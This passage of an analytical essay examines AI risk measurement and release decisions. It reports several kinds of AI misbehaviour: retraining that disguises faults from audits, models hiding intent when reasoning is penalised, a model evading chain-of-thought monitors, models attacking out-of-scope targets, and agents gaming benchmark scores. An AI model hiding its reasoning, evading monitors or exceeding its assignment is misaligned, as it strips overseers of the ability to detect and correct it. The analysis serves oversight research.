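Training against the audit's own findings can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose a dangerous model fails an audit. Retraining has a 60 per cent chance of removing the fault, a 20 per cent chance of removing only the sign that the audit detects, and a 20 per cent chance of changing nothing. If the retrained model passes, there is still a 25 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Repeating the audit can't lower that figure, because the model will pass every time whether the fault is gone or only disguised. If the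 model also passes an unrelated audit that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, the figure could fall to about 6 per cent.

The retraining was still worthwhile because it removed the fault 60 per cent of the time, but it made the audit much weaker evidence. A signal helps developers measure a danger only while the two are correlated, and training against the signal rewards even changes that remove the signal and leave the danger in place. Developers therefore can't fully rely on one signal both to measure a danger and to reduce it.

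Estimates of how quickly repeated use makes an audit less reliable are guesses. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed audits could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could cause a failure. He suggests asking a team that knows every audit to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the audits may not be good enough. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

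Chen and colleagues trained models directly against safety tests but held some measures back. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small model, had about 30 minutes on one processor to carry it out, and then saw the scores. It could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions.

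The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. This made it hard for an agent to do well by exploiting the quirks of a single benchmark.

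The gains also appeared on measures the agents had not optimised. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a withheld benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on the chosen methods. Their final test, whose results they did not use for selection, was Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through simulated conversations. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

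This is good evidence that training against tests can make models safer if the tests are varied and the researchers hold some back. The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for people, but the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

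In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time to raise its score on Petri itself. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which makes it less likely that test recognition explains the higher score. The improvement may well be real, but because the training targeted Petri, a higher Petri score is no longer independent evidence of it.

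Faults that no benchmark covers are a harder problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer might then trust a model it had failed to align. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

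OpenAI kept some of its tests independent by building them after it finished training Astra. In one, a model doing office work meets a barrier, such as a denied request for access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In another test, built after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. Sol made a substantial attack on it 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

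The UK's AI Security Institute then tested Astra on its own simulation of difficult hacking tasks. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, the contrast with OpenAI's result of zero suggests that a developer's own new tests may stay too close to what it had in mind during training.

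### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers can read it before release to measure risk, and they can reduce risk with a live monitor that reads it and stops harmful actions. Both uses depend on *monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

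Training can easily spoil this signal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. A developer that did this would lower its estimate of the risk much more than the risk itself, and would also make its live monitor less effective. OpenAI therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

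The same concern appears in OpenAI's recent training guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. The graders can still penalise a bad action, and a separate monitor can read the reasoning without affecting the reward.

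Astra's results suggest that this precaution is not enough. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. It was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. When staff told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Yet OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

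OpenAI is also quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the change. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI's example and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

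Lower monitorability also makes some of Astra's better results harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated Astra and Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Such a large difference in detection seems unlikely, since Astra also did better on tests that scored its actions, but part of the improvement may not be real.

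OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's primary protection and monitoring an additional layer. It also says the findings show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One option OpenAI is investigating is monitoring activations, which would rely more on interpretability.

OpenAI has also published datasets and code for testing monitorability, so that other developers can report results for their own models. Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers to score better on such tests, so that the researchers reveal more in their reasoning. If that worked, it would make the live monitor more effective, but developers would need different tests to check whether the training had worked.

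## What happens when the estimate is too optimistic?

Most of the arithmetic so far assumes that the developer's estimates are right on average. Suppose instead that a developer always estimates the risk at a fifth of its true value, perhaps because its models recognise tests and behave well during them. If its line is still 10 in 10,000, the developer raises capability until its estimate reaches that line, at which point the true risk is 50 in 10,000.

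More generally, if a developer underestimates risk by a factor *b* and deploys up to a line L, the true risk settles at about

*b* × L

This holds only for small risks, since a probability can't go above 1. Under the survival formula used earlier, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − L)ᵇ, which gives 49.9 in 10,000 here. With a line at 10 per cent, a fivefold error would make the true risk 41 per cent, not 50.

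| Developer's error | Safety work (S) | Capability (C) | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates fivefold | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Underestimates fivefold | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| None | 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Overestimates twofold | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

*Risks are chances in 10,000.*

Doubling the safety work leaves the optimistic developer's true risk at 50, because the developer uses the whole gain to increase capability. Fully correcting the estimate lowers the true risk to 10, and a partial correction, from a fivefold underestimate to a fourfold one, lowers it to 40. But if the developer was too pessimistic, correcting the estimate raises the true risk from 5 to 10.

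The comparison depends on the developer deploying right up to its line. Suppose instead that it is below the line because the most capable system it can build has only 1 unit of capability. With 1,000 units of safety work, the true risk is 10 and the developer thinks it is 2. Learning the truth doesn't change what it releases, whereas doubling the safety work halves the true risk to 5.

A developer is unlikely to discover a fivefold error from experience. If the true risk per release were 50 in 10,000 rather than the estimated 10, it would still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 releases without a catastrophe, compared with 90 per cent if the estimate were right. It also has little incentive to look for the error, because correcting it would mean giving up four fifths of its capability. Banks that set their capital by their own risk models face a similar temptation. A fivefold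 safety margin would cancel the error, but a developer would keep one only if it already suspected a large error.

### Overrating safety work

Trammell's developer, which has no fixed line and weighs the danger against the benefits, can make the same mistake. Suppose it thinks twice as much safety work has been done as actually has. It then chooses C = 2S − k instead of S − k. If k = 0, the developer believes survival is 0.368, as before, but it is actually e⁻², or 0.135. More safety work doesn't raise survival, because the developer doubles that too. Correcting the mistake raises it to 0.368.

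With k = 2 and 10 units of safety work, the mistaken developer deploys 18 units of capability rather than 8, and survival is 0.165 rather than 0.449. Doubling the safety work lowers survival further, to 0.150.

An optimistic estimate does more harm if the exaggeration grows with the amount of safety work. If 4 units of safety work look like 8 to the developer and 9 units look like 27, then at k = 0 survival falls from 0.135 with 4 units to 0.050 with 9. More safety work therefore lowers survival, whereas a developer with accurate estimates would only have cancelled its effect. Safety work raises survival if the developer increasingly underrates it. For example, if 4 units look like 2 and 9 units look like 3, survival rises from 0.607 to 0.717. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that developers underrate, although he admits that it's hard to do such work in secret when a developer has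 to know about a technique to use it.

Overrating a mitigation is a measurement error, even though the mitigation changes the system. Suppose a developer with accurate estimates is at its line of 10 in 10,000. It adds a filter that halves the risk, but believes the filter removes 90 per cent of it. The developer now estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000, so it raises capability enough to increase the risk tenfold and return to the line. The true risk is then 10 × ½ × 10 = 50 in 10,000, five times what it was before the developer added the filter.

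In that example, the filter works and no test of the underlying model is wrong. The developer's only mistake is the 90 per cent estimate. Testing the filter and finding the real figure would bring the true risk back to 10 and leave the developer with twice the capability it had at the start.

### A test that catches less than the developer thinks

In the earlier example, three systems in ten are dangerous and the line is at 2 per cent. A dangerous system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 0.1 per cent for a safe one. Suppose the developer believes its test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous systems, when it actually catches 40 per cent.

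Of every 100 systems, 70 safe ones pass, and so do 18 dangerous ones. The true risk of a system that passes is therefore

(0.1 × 70 + 10 × 18) / 88 = 2.1 per cent

which is above the line. The developer, expecting only 1.5 dangerous systems among those that pass, puts the figure at 0.31 per cent and releases all 88.

| Share the developer thinks the test catches | Share it really catches | Estimate after a pass | True risk after a pass | Risk taken per system assessed |
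|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| 95% | 40% | 0.31% | 2.1% | 1.87% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0 |
| 40% | 95% | 2.1% | 0.31% | 0 |

If the developer learned how poor its test was, it would stop releasing systems and its risk would fall from 1.87 per cent to zero. A developer that underrated a good test would start releasing systems once it learned how good the test was, raising its risk from zero to 0.22 per cent.

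Overestimating the test's catch rate often doesn't change what the developer does. As before, any catch rate above about 45 per cent is enough for the developer to release whatever passes, so a developer who believes that the test catches 95 per cent when it catches 60 is overconfident but makes the same decision. The error also makes no difference when only one system in ten is dangerous, because the developer would then release any system that passed, regardless of the catch rate.

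A test could plausibly miss more than half of the faults it is meant to find. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, points out that a 97 per cent pass rate means something very different if the test detects 60 per cent of faults than if it detects 99 per cent. Its author ran more thorough checks on solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and found bugs in 38.5 per cent of the AI-written solutions that had passed every test. The checks also found bugs in 17.4 per cent of the official solutions, so some of the apparent bugs were probably disagreements about what a program should do with odd inputs.

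The post proposes borrowing *mutation testing* from software engineering. Researchers would train faults into copies of a model and count how many the test detects. They could also vary the strength of a fault to find the weakest version that the test detects. For example, they could make a model flatter its users in 5 per cent of conversations, then 10, and so on up to 50.

Checking whether a test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models takes few planted models. Suppose the developer plants ten and accepts the 95 per cent figure only if the test catches at least eight. A test that does catch 95 per cent would fail this check about 1 per cent of the time, and a test that catches only 40 per cent would pass about 1 per cent of the time. The developer needed thousands of trials in the earlier tables because it was looking for rare events, whereas catching a planted model is common.

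But the developer learns only how well the test catches faults that somebody thought to plant, which could be cruder than those that arise in ordinary training. The post acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits this method too, and that retraining large models for it is expensive, though relying on a test of unknown quality would presumably be worse.

### Picking the safest-looking system

An estimate can be too optimistic even if every test is unbiased. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true risk of 20 in 10,000, and tests each version once. As in the earlier example of safety margins, the standard error is half a power of ten, or about a factor of three. The developer picks the version with the lowest estimate.

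That version is most likely the one whose risk was underestimated the most. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, and 10^(1.54 × 0.5) is about 5.9. So the lowest estimate is typically too low by a factor of about 5.9, which puts it at about 3.4 in 10,000, well below a line at 10 in 10,000.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They had in mind an executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated value and is disappointed on average, even though each estimate was unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average disappointment when all the options have the same true value, which is about 0.85 standard errors with three options and about 2 with thirty.

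| Systems compared | Typical understatement, standard error 0.5 | Typical understatement, standard error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 3.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 30 | 10.5 times | 3.2 times |

Selection also makes a release much more likely. All ten versions are twice as dangerous as the line allows, yet there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one has an estimate below the line. If the developer had trained only one such version, the chance would have been 27 per cent.

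The effect is weaker when some versions really are safer than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* their paper (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If they are one standard error apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard errors, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a spacing of one, because of an error in the simulation. The curse was more than twice as strong as its discoverers first thought.)

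Picking the version with the lowest estimated risk is still sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who worked on the same problem independently, stresses that the decision-maker's only mistake is in valuing what they chose. But a developer with a deployment line also uses the estimate to decide whether that version is safe enough to release, so an optimistic estimate can lead it to release a version that is riskier than the line allows.

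### Correcting for selection

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical of such systems before comparing it with anything, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If *m* is the logarithm of a typical system's risk and *x* is the logarithm of the estimate, the adjusted value is

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the test and τ is how much true risks vary from one system to another, both in powers of ten. As systems differ more, *w* rises from close to zero, where the developer should mostly ignore the test, to close to 1, where the developer should mostly believe it.

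If typical systems have a risk of 20 in 10,000 and true risks don't vary at all, the lucky estimate of 3.4 should be adjusted to 20. If τ is 0.25, the adjusted estimate is 14, and the developer should still withhold the system. If τ is 0.5, it is 8.2, which is under the line. The release decision therefore depends on τ, which nobody knows. Readers raised this objection in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. One wrote that it wasn't obvious which starting belief to use, and another worried that the adjustment could mask old mistakes instead of removing them.

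Shrinkage can also change which model looks safest. Suppose model A's risk is estimated at 6 in 10,000 by a careful evaluation, with a standard error of 0.1 on the natural-log scale, and model B's at 4 in 10,000 by a rough one, with a standard error of 0.5. If typical risk is 20 in 10,000 and τ is 0.5 on the same log scale, the adjusted estimates are 6.3 for A and 8.9 for B. The developer should prefer A despite its higher original estimate, because that estimate is more precise and so shrinks less toward the typical risk.

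A simpler remedy is to test the chosen system again and judge it only by the new result. The luck that made it look best in the first round doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the developer releases one of the ten dangerous versions drops from 96 per cent to about 26 per cent.

Retesting works only if the second test differs enough from the first. If the two use similar prompts, or if the model recognises both tests, some of the original error will return. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the second estimate is still typically 2.4 times too low. The developer must also accept the second result. If it responds to a bad one by retesting another version, and continues until one of the ten versions has passed both rounds, the chance of a dangerous release rises back to 54 per cent.

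Suppose the test only passes or fails a model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, one in ten of which produces an aligned model. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned works out to 50 per cent. If the developer instead uses the test as a training signal, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance is probably still about 10 per cent. A developer that assumed 50 per cent in both cases would understate the chance of misalignment in the second, where it is probably about 90 per cent.

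The post is a thought experiment that treats the training ideas as independent, an assumption one commenter doubted. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the post's neat division of tests into those for training and those for checking.

### Several developers with the same line

Selection can happen without anybody choosing between systems. Suppose five developers could each release a similar system with a true risk of 20 in 10,000. Their estimates have independent errors of the same size as before, and each developer would release if its own estimate were 10 in 10,000 or lower. The lowest of the five estimates is typically too low by a factor of 3.8, at about 5 in 10,000, and the developer that made it releases first.

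Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem for any action that one member of a group can take alone. If each of N people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In their example, the action does as much harm as the standard error in people's judgements. One person would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all and makes unbiased errors, but the most optimistic person's judgement decides whether the action happens.

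For the five developers, *p* is 27 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases its system is 80 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare several ways of deciding together, including a vote, pooling everyone's information, and a deliberately arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides. Applying these rules to the five developers gives the following results.

| Who decides | Chance of release if the true risk is 20 | Chance of release if the true risk is 5 |
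|---|---|---|
| Any developer for itself | 80% | Over 99% |
| One developer for all five | 27% | 73% |
| A majority of the five | 13% | 87% |
| All five, by averaging their estimates | 9% | 91% |

*Risks are chances in 10,000, and the line is at 10. The average is of the logarithms.*

A group that decides together will sometimes hold back a system that was safe enough. But if the group averages its members' estimates, it is no more likely to wrongly hold back a system than to wrongly release one, and it is less likely to make either mistake than one developer deciding alone.

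Developers can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Each could ask what the risk would probably be if its own estimate were the lowest, much as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems worth. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, two people should each act only when the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 standard errors, and four people only when it exceeds about 1. As a crude version of this, the five developers could each divide the line by 3.8 and release only if their estimate is 2.6 or less. They would have to know roughly how many others could release such a system, and they would all have to make the same correction.

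### When developers share the same error

The table's last two rows assume independent errors. If all five developers rely on the same test and it makes the same error for each of them, pooling their estimates adds nothing. The chance that somebody releases the system falls from 80 per cent to 27 per cent because no developer is more optimistic than the rest, but when the shared test is too optimistic, all five release it.

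On average, 1.4 of the five developers release a dangerous system, whether their errors are independent or they all make the same error. With independent errors, one or two developers often release one. With a shared error, all five do, but less often. If each release adds its own danger, the risk is the same in both cases. If the developers average their estimates and all abide by the result, the risk falls by two thirds when their errors are independent, but by only about a fifth when half of the variance in their errors is shared.

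A common test can still make sense when one release may be enough to do most of the harm, for example by making a dangerous model available for anyone to copy, because preventing the first release then matters a great deal. A common test could also be more precise than the ones it replaces. If one outside evaluator had half the standard error of any developer, and all five developers followed its result, they would wrongly release the system 11 per cent of the time, which is nearly as good as averaging five independent estimates.

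Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about voting, which they expect to reduce a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent. AI developers' errors probably overlap a good deal, because they use many of the same public benchmarks and a model that recognises one company's tests may well recognise another's. An outside evaluator therefore adds more by using a different method than by running a slightly different version of the company's own tests, even if the different tests are individually no better.

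### How much the curse matters for AI

The unilateralist's curse applies when people act alone, and in many fields they don't. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to find those side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups, though not the AI of 2016.

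Bostrom and colleagues raise a different objection to their own conclusion. Many people who acted alone against their peers' judgement did a lot of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, takes up the objection to argue against their conclusion.

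That counterweight seems less necessary for AI companies, which already have commercial reasons to release. Competition can also make a developer's optimism about itself more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build very powerful AI, where a catastrophe would hurt both. If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it wants to deploy first, and the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it wants to deploy. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. A developer only has to think its system is safer than its rival's, even if it doesn't think it is safe, and when both rivals think this, at least one must be wrong.

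### When a good result stops further testing

Even an accurate result can raise the risk if a developer stops investigating because of it. In the case where one system in ten is dangerous and the developer scores a release as +1 and a catastrophe as −50, a perfect test was worth 0.4 per system. Suppose the only perfect test is a long audit that lowers the score by 0.3. The developer runs it, and the risk taken is 0.09 per cent per system assessed.

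Suppose the developer now gets a free, quick test that catches 40 per cent of the dangerous systems and passes every safe one. Among the systems that pass, 6.25 per cent are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system gives the developer an expected net loss of 4 (50 × 0.1, less the benefit of 1), so auditing a system that passed is worth 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Because the audit costs more than that, the developer skips it and releases every system that passes, and the risk taken rises to 0.69 per cent.

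This developer knows exactly how good the quick test is, and its estimate of 0.72 per cent for a system that passes is correct. By its own scoring it is slightly better off, at 0.615 per system instead of 0.555, because it saves the cost of the audits, but everyone else faces nearly eight times the risk.

A developer that overrates the quick test is even easier to reassure. If it thinks the test catches 95 per cent of dangerous systems, it will value an audit after a pass at only about 0.02. It would then turn down an audit at a tenth of the price, even though the real value is still 0.25.

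In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse this kind of false reassurance in people who take AI advice, such as a doctor who sees an AI risk score before deciding whether to order more tests. Even free advice can make the doctor's final decision worse on average, because the doctor sometimes becomes confident enough to stop testing when more tests would have provided valuable information. As the advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better. This resembles the earlier finding that a test is most dangerous when it is barely good enough for a developer to act on.

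They also prove that advice can't do this when there are only two possibilities to tell apart. The example of the quick test has only two, but the proof doesn't cover it because it assumes that people can buy as much or as little checking as they like, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty the checking removes. The audit in the example costs 0.3 however little there is left to learn. With three possibilities, as when a patient may be mildly ill, severely ill or likely to be harmed by the treatment, false reassurance can occur even under their assumption.

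If the developer committed to the audit before seeing the quick result, the risk taken would stay at 0.09 per cent. But the developer would then be paying for audits that were no longer worth the money by its own correct estimates, so someone else would probably have to hold it to the commitment.

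## What have developers done when tests were clear, alarming or inconclusive?

In the worked examples, a test moves an estimate to one side of a line, and the developer releases or withholds the system. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained about ten actual decisions on their most capable models, mostly in announcements and system cards (the safety reports published with new models). These decisions were less clear-cut, and often the developer released the model anyway but added safeguards because of what the tests showed or failed to show.

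| Case | What the tests showed | What the developer did | Effect of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unclear whether it needed stronger protections | Released it with them | Tightened deployment |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of dangerous ability in biology | Released it with stronger safeguards | Tightened deployment |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No definitive evidence of dangerous ability in hacking | Released it with stronger safeguards | Tightened deployment |
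| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Models near the thresholds, but unclear whether over them | Rewrote the policy | Moved the line |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Low catastrophic risk under the policy, but a large jump in ability | Gave access only to selected organisations | Tightened deployment beyond the policy |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Below the higher thresholds | Released it | No visible change |
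| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical ability in hacking | Delayed it, added safeguards, limited some functions | Tightened deployment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions | Shelved it | Blocked a release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical in hacking, High in AI self-improvement | Released it with wider monitoring and stricter filters | Tightened safeguards |

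### Safeguards added in doubt

Until 2026, Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated attackers short of a state. It added classifiers that blocked dangerous answers as the model wrote them, wider monitoring for jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic could not yet show that the model was far enough below one.

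Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections. When it released its next model, Claude Opus 4, it had ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3 but had not determined whether ASL-3 itself was necessary, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. This gave its staff time to improve the protections before it was certain they were needed. The protections required moderately more computing and blocked some harmless questions by mistake.

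OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a terminal and connect to outside services. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the High safeguards anyway.

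The same thing happened with hacking. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes one coding model as very capable in this area but still below High. OpenAI could no longer rule out High for the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It made that model the first to launch with the High safeguards for cybersecurity, although it again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

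Inconclusive tests therefore led developers to take more precautions with all three releases, but did not stop any of them. If the safeguards worked, they lowered the true risk whether or not the models were over the threshold.

### How a sharper test could remove a safeguard

When a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, better measurement may let it remove them. Suppose the developer applies safeguards unless it is at least 95 per cent sure that a model is below a threshold. On some scale of ability, the threshold is 100 and the model scores 90, with a standard error of 10. That leaves a 16 per cent chance that the model is really over the threshold, so the developer keeps the safeguards. If a better test gives the same score with a standard error of 5, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and the developer can remove the safeguards even though the model hasn't changed.

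This can raise the risk taken. Suppose 16 per cent of the models in this position are over the threshold. Without safeguards, such a model has a risk of 20 in 10,000, and a model below the threshold has a risk of 2. The safeguards remove three quarters of the risk in both cases. While the developer is in doubt, it protects every model, and the average risk is

0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 1.22 in 10,000

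With a perfect test, it protects only the models that are over the threshold, and the average risk is

0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × 2 = 2.48 in 10,000

A test that misses a fifth of the models over the threshold raises the average further, to 2.96. Users get fewer wrongly blocked answers in return, which may justify the increase. But when a developer starts with safeguards on, or starts by withholding the model, more information can only lead it to relax its precautions.

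When Anthropic released Opus 4, it planned to keep testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It doesn't seem to have done so. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that it had been working to improve the protections since introducing them. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or strengthening them, so a precaution for a model that might have been below the threshold became a minimum for later models.

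None of these announcements or system cards reports a developer relaxing a safeguard because later tests found less danger. One likely reason is that models improved faster than the tests, so doubt about the models grew. Another is that developers gain little by removing a protection from the current model if they expect the next one to need it.

Anthropic narrowed one security requirement in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's change log, the amended standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor and did not attribute it to any finding that insiders were less dangerous, so this is an example of a developer changing its line rather than of measurement leading to looser deployment.

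OpenAI also expects to loosen some of Astra's safeguards. At launch, it predicted that they would restrict users more than it ultimately intended, and it planned to adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. To do this, it has to measure how often its filters stop harmless work, which is different from measuring how dangerous the model is. If a better filter stops harmless work less often but blocks just as much dangerous work, the risk stays the same.

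### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Inconclusive tests had a very different effect in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy. Anthropic said that some models had clearly approached a threshold but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed it, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models had reached the stage described earlier, where passing the quick tests does not show whether the risk is low or high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

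Automated research raised the same difficulty. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research ability, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much like the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but wrote that its evaluation process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer on Opus 5.

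When test results were ambiguous, Anthropic could still add safeguards to its own models, but it had more trouble making the case to others. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also expected that by the time it reached the highest levels, governments would be helping with protections that no single company could provide. But the possibility that a model had crossed a threshold turned out to be a weak argument for collective action, and governments moved slowly in any case.

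The highest levels also looked impossible for a company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose. It decided instead to change the policy before any of its models reached those levels.

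The central change was to Anthropic's promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. In the new policy, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally. It argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

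The same kind of uncertain result led to stronger safeguards in one case and a weaker commitment in the other. The main difference was how hard it would be to meet the line's requirements. By Anthropic's account, it could put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. Some of what it had planned for the later levels might have been impossible.

Better tests might not have kept the old policy in place. If a test had shown that a model was clearly over one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required protections that Anthropic didn't know how to build, and Anthropic would have had to pause or change the rule. It would then have been under more pressure to change the rule, but the public case for government action would also have been stronger.

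Well before the rewrite, a forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, though it had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic announced at the same time that the model didn't need ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

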